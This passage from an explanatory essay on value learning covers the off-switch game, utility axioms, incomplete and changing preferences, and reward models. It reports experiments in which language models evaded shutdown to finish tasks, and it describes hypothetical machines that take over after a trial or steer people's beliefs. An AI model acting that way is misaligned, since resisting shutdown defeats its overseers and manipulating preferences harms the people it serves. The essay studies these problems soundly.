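The compensation in the last two rows is like the one Armstrong proposed for changes in an agent's values. It works only if the machine has nothing to gain by bypassing the button, and Carey thinks a small gain is as realistic as a small loss.

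These examples don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine has the correct posterior. Carey points out that a wrong prior would have the same effect as the sign error. Testing the machine's model first may not help. Suppose a machine follows orders for a trial period and takes over only if it predicted them accurately. If it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it will record both as the same action and predict every order perfectly. After the trial, it may choose the bad action every time, which would mean never shutting down if shutting down was the good action.

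Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that designers can verify, that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong, and that the machine has no incentive to remove.

Benavoli and colleagues take up the same problem, citing experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes evaded a shutdown instruction so they could finish their tasks. They propose ordering the machine's preferences lexicographically. The machine first compares actions by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience.

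They add that such a preference is hard to learn from feedback, because whether a person wants the machine off depends on the instruction that person has just given. If designers build the preference in instead, the machine will stop even when carrying on would be better according to its posterior. It must still recognise the instruction, which Carey's machine with the merged actions could not do.

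## Is there a single utility function to find?

Hadamard's first condition for a well-posed problem is that a solution exists. In the Bayesian version, the solution is a posterior over utility functions, which can exist even if the person has no utility function. The inference then shows no sign of failure, and the learner becomes confident in a utility function that doesn't describe the person.

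### What the axioms require

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list its four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
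- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** preferences vary continuously with the probabilities. If coffee ranks between tea and water, some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good as coffee.
- **Independence:** a preference between A and B survives if both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

A person who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. If any axiom fails, no utility function represents all the person's preferences in this way.

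Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, coffee over cocoa 80 per cent of the time, and cocoa over tea 80 per cent of the time. No utility function can put tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea. But under a Boltzmann mapping every choice has a positive probability, so the posterior forms as usual. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the condition that determines where it settles. If the learner sees every pair equally often and has unlimited data, the best-fitting utilities û satisfy, for each option a,

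Σ_c σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where the sums run over the other options and p(a, c) is the share of choices in which a beats c. For each drink the right-hand side is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Equal utilities make the left-hand side 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the learner concludes that the three drinks are equally good. After 100 comparisons of each pair, a learner with a broad prior puts the difference between any two drinks at about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.16. It is nearly certain that the person doesn't care, although they have a clear preference in every pair.

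A separate statistical check would expose the error, because the learner predicts a 50–50 split for every pair and the person's choices split 80–20.

Preferences can also depend on which other options are available. *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress remembers that there is also cherry pie, he switches to blueberry. A Boltzmann-rational person can't do this systematically, because adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the other two.

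Some choices of this kind are sensible. The same essay describes a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake so as not to seem greedy. Suppose three slices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the guest, and embarrassment at taking the largest slice on the plate subtracts 2. The guest takes the middle slice. If someone has already taken the largest, the embarrassment applies to the middle slice and reduces its value to 0, so the guest takes the smallest. No utility function that depends only on the slice taken fits both choices, but one that also depends on which slices are on the plate does.

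So a designer can often restore a utility function by describing outcomes in more detail. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that once utility can depend on the whole course of events, the candidates again include a degenerate function that values only what the person actually did. That function predicts nothing about what the person would want next.

### Choices without a preference

Critics attack completeness more than any other axiom. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a traveller with no preference between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The traveller may find the two equally good, or may have no way to trade money against architecture. A small discount on Lisbon can distinguish these cases. If the two were equally good, the discount would make the traveller prefer Lisbon. If the traveller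 prefers discounted Lisbon to full-price Lisbon but still has no preference between discounted Lisbon and Barcelona, the options are incommensurable and completeness fails.

Suppose the traveller tosses a coin to choose between the cities but takes the discounted Lisbon trip over the full-price one 99 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model, fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, gives discounted Lisbon a utility 0.74 higher than Barcelona's, and Barcelona a utility 0.74 higher than full-price Lisbon's. A machine that acts on these numbers will always book discounted Lisbon over Barcelona, although the traveller has no such preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a machine might similarly steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have formed a view.

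Wang notes that a traveller who chooses Lisbon once may have already preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking further. Repeated choices with small improvements can rule out a Boltzmann-rational traveller who finds the cities equally good, but not one who has a definite preference and finds it hard to judge between different cities.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing people to choose between incomparable options makes them look less rational than they are, because they may choose differently when asked again. This is a problem in the off-switch game, where a machine has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look noisy.

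Defenders of completeness argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose a person to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the person worse off by their own standards. A traveller with a discounted ticket to Lisbon might swap it for a ticket to Barcelona, having no preference between the two, and then swap that for a full-price ticket to Lisbon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a reply by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that the traveller can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up. This seems a good answer, and in any case experiments have found incomplete preferences in people.

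Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to balance the person's objectives. The machine has a preference only when all the models agree. Suppose Lisbon scores 4 for architecture and 8 for affordability, and Barcelona scores 8 and 4. With weights of 0.45 on architecture and 0.55 on affordability, Lisbon wins by 6.2 to 5.8. With the weights swapped, Barcelona wins by the same margin. The two models still disagree if Lisbon's affordability rises to 8.5, but both prefer Lisbon if it rises to 9, so they pass the small-improvement test.

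These models resemble the ensembles that researchers use to measure uncertainty. More data should bring the models in such an ensemble into agreement, but here lasting disagreement is the correct result. Wang has not tested the idea.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that such methods only postpone the problem. To act, the machine must still either weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. An arbitrary pick is harmless when the choice is between holidays. Asking is better for a grave decision, but a self-driving car often has no time to ask.

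### Which of a person's preferences count?

A person's tastes may change while the machine is serving them. If they are only finding out what they like, a fixed utility function may still underlie their choices. But people also change what they value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world.

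In one of their examples, a machine can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present view but turns him into a believer, who scores every further theory at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, converting him gives the highest total over any period longer than two steps.

No policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous and compare eight rules for deciding which views count.

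| What the machine maximises or requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Reward by the person's view at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Reward by their view at the end | It converts Bob, and his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward by their view at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
| Reward by the views they would have had without the machine | It can't help them improve on those views, and may still influence them |
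| Reward by their view at each moment, with no influence on their views | It can often do nothing |
| Immediate reward only | It may offer clickbait, which pleases now and destroys trust later |
| Reward by one view that the designer selects | Somebody must know which view is right |
| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every view they could come to hold | It can often do nothing |

Using the starting view still leaves an incentive to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet.

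More evidence can't resolve this ambiguity, because a learner could know exactly what Bob wants now and what he would want after each possible action, and still not know which of those preferences to satisfy. The guarantee that a Bayesian learner can't steer its own target also fails, because it assumes that the utility function is settled before the learner acts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through the interaction itself. A machine judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences can therefore succeed by shaping what people want.

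### Many people, one reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many annotators without including in its input who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the criterion they were applying.

They prove that a standard reward model then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

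BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, and an option counts as beating itself half the time. The proof uses the fitting condition given earlier, whose right-hand side is an option's total share of wins. An option with a higher total must have a higher fitted utility to satisfy that condition.

The numbers in one of their proofs also work for a café with 100 customers who always choose what they value most:

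| Customers | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Sixty per cent of customers prefer tea to coffee, and tea's average utility is more than twice coffee's. The reward model still ranks coffee first, because 90 per cent of customers prefer coffee to water, while only 60 per cent prefer tea to water. If nobody had been asked about water, the model would have ranked tea first. The pooled ranking of tea and coffee therefore depends on a third option, although each customer's own preferences are consistent.

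The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 tea-drinkers claimed to prefer water to coffee, coffee's count would fall to 0.40 and tea would win.

A better method of fitting the same comparisons can't always recover the average utilities. Suppose tea is worth 0 to everyone, and half the customers prefer coffee to tea. Coffee might be worth 3 to that half and −1 to the rest, or 1 to that half and −3 to the rest. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but coffee's average utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks options by average utility if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option, but differences in taste rarely meet that condition.

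Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of utilities. In one version option a has mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a, and the mapping becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about an option or judge it by different criteria.

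They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no labels to show the models which criterion applied. They then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of pairs. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution did so in 13 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. When the same model scored answers by their mean, it rated the harmful answer higher in 32 per cent of pairs, so the improvement came from marking down disputed answers.

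The mapping treats the utilities of two answers as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both, so it loses the information that people who like one answer tend to dislike another. Recording who gave each judgement would let a learner infer a utility function for each person. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give each person, which raises the problem of scale again.

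### Concepts that may not match the world

Even one person with stable, complete preferences may value things that the learner can't find. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on variables in their own picture of the world, such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see. People want others to be happy, not merely to look happy. But someone may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies or frustrates that wish.

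Let Z be the set of situations as the person conceives them, and S the set of states in the learner's model. The person's utility function u is defined on Z, so the learner can't apply it to a state s in S without a translation τ from S to Z, which gives s the value u(τ(s)). The learner could avoid the translation by adopting the person's picture of the world, but then its predictions would be as bad as the person's.

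Lang and colleagues assume the translation is available in their model of partial observation, because the person is unsure which course of events occurred but describes each one in the same terms as the learner. Wentworth thinks that some concepts, such as "tree", pick out patterns that any good model of the world would contain. For other concepts, the translation may be undecided until a new case forces a decision. Sotala (2016) gives a legal example in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. American law traditionally held that landowners owned everything above their land, without limit. Once there were aeroplanes, this rule, taken literally, would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A record of which claims landowners had preferred would not have settled the question, because it left out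 their reasons for wanting the space above their land.

### Should the target be a utility function at all?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, there are no correct weights to discover, and assuming a utility function is already a moral commitment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to the idea that a person's brain computes a single utility function. That objection is weaker, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that people who satisfy its axioms choose *as if* they had one.

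Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align machines with standards that the people affected agree on and that suit the machine's role, such as the standards of a good assistant. Wang replies that these standards can also conflict with no common scale for weighing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward function is often adequate for a narrow task like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. Whether a utility function exists may therefore depend on how wide a range of decisions the machine is meant to handle.

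One reply to the critics is to let the learner consider richer descriptions of people. Bayes' rule works for these too, but each description needs a larger feedback mapping.

| What the learner infers | What the mapping must add |
|---|---|
| A set of permissible utility functions | How the person picks when these disagree |
| A utility function for each moment | How tastes change, including in response to the machine |
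| A utility function for each person | Who gave which feedback, or how tastes are distributed |
| A utility function over the person's concepts | How these correspond to the learner's states |

As before, the added flexibility reduces identifiability. Even with a posterior over Bob's successive tastes, or over the tastes of 100 customers, we would still have to decide which of those tastes to serve.

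Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a mapping with three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, combines these judgements as far as they can, and then decides. A learner could in principle work backwards through these stages. But the researchers doubt that choices alone reveal enough, and suggest using language models as a source of information about what evaluative words mean.

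Another reply uses the structure of people's values to fill in what their behaviour doesn't show. Most people have never had to flee a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict that they wouldn't want one there. de Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains this by the way people value some things as means to others. In a simplified version of his formula, the value of an outcome o is

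V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x (E[V | o] − E[V | not o])

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and each term of the sum is the difference that o makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further matter x. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. A learner that knows her beliefs and sees that vaccination is worth 6 can infer that flu is worth −100. It can then work out that a mask that cuts the risk from 10 to 7 per cent is worth 3, although she has never chosen one. A learner that recorded only "vaccination: 6" would go on offering vaccines after she had become immune.

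This reply stays fully Bayesian and adds the person's beliefs about causes to the mapping. It helps the learner generalise, but it assumes that the basic values exist and can be weighed against each other, so it doesn't answer Berlin. It also leaves open what to do when a value rests on a mistake, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of someone who smokes only because they think it harmless.

A more radical reply gives up the idea of a true utility function and treats the learned one as something people build for a purpose. *Learning (meta-)preferences* aims for a set of preferences "adequate for human survival and flourishing". It starts from what a person's choices reveal and corrects for influences they would disown, such as prejudice. A person may also want the options they don't choose to have no effect on their decision. That wish would correct Morgenbesser's order, but a further wish to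 be polite would leave the guest's choice of cake uncorrected.

A learner can still use Bayes' rule here, because it can be uncertain about what a person would disown and gather evidence on it. The feedback mapping must then cover people's statements about their own preferences as well as their choices. But the designer chooses the rule for combining these wishes into one utility function, and no feedback mapping makes that rule true or false. People can judge the rule only by whether they accept what the machine does with the result. Since the machine could influence that judgement through the questions it asks, the essay suggests using evidence the machine can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.
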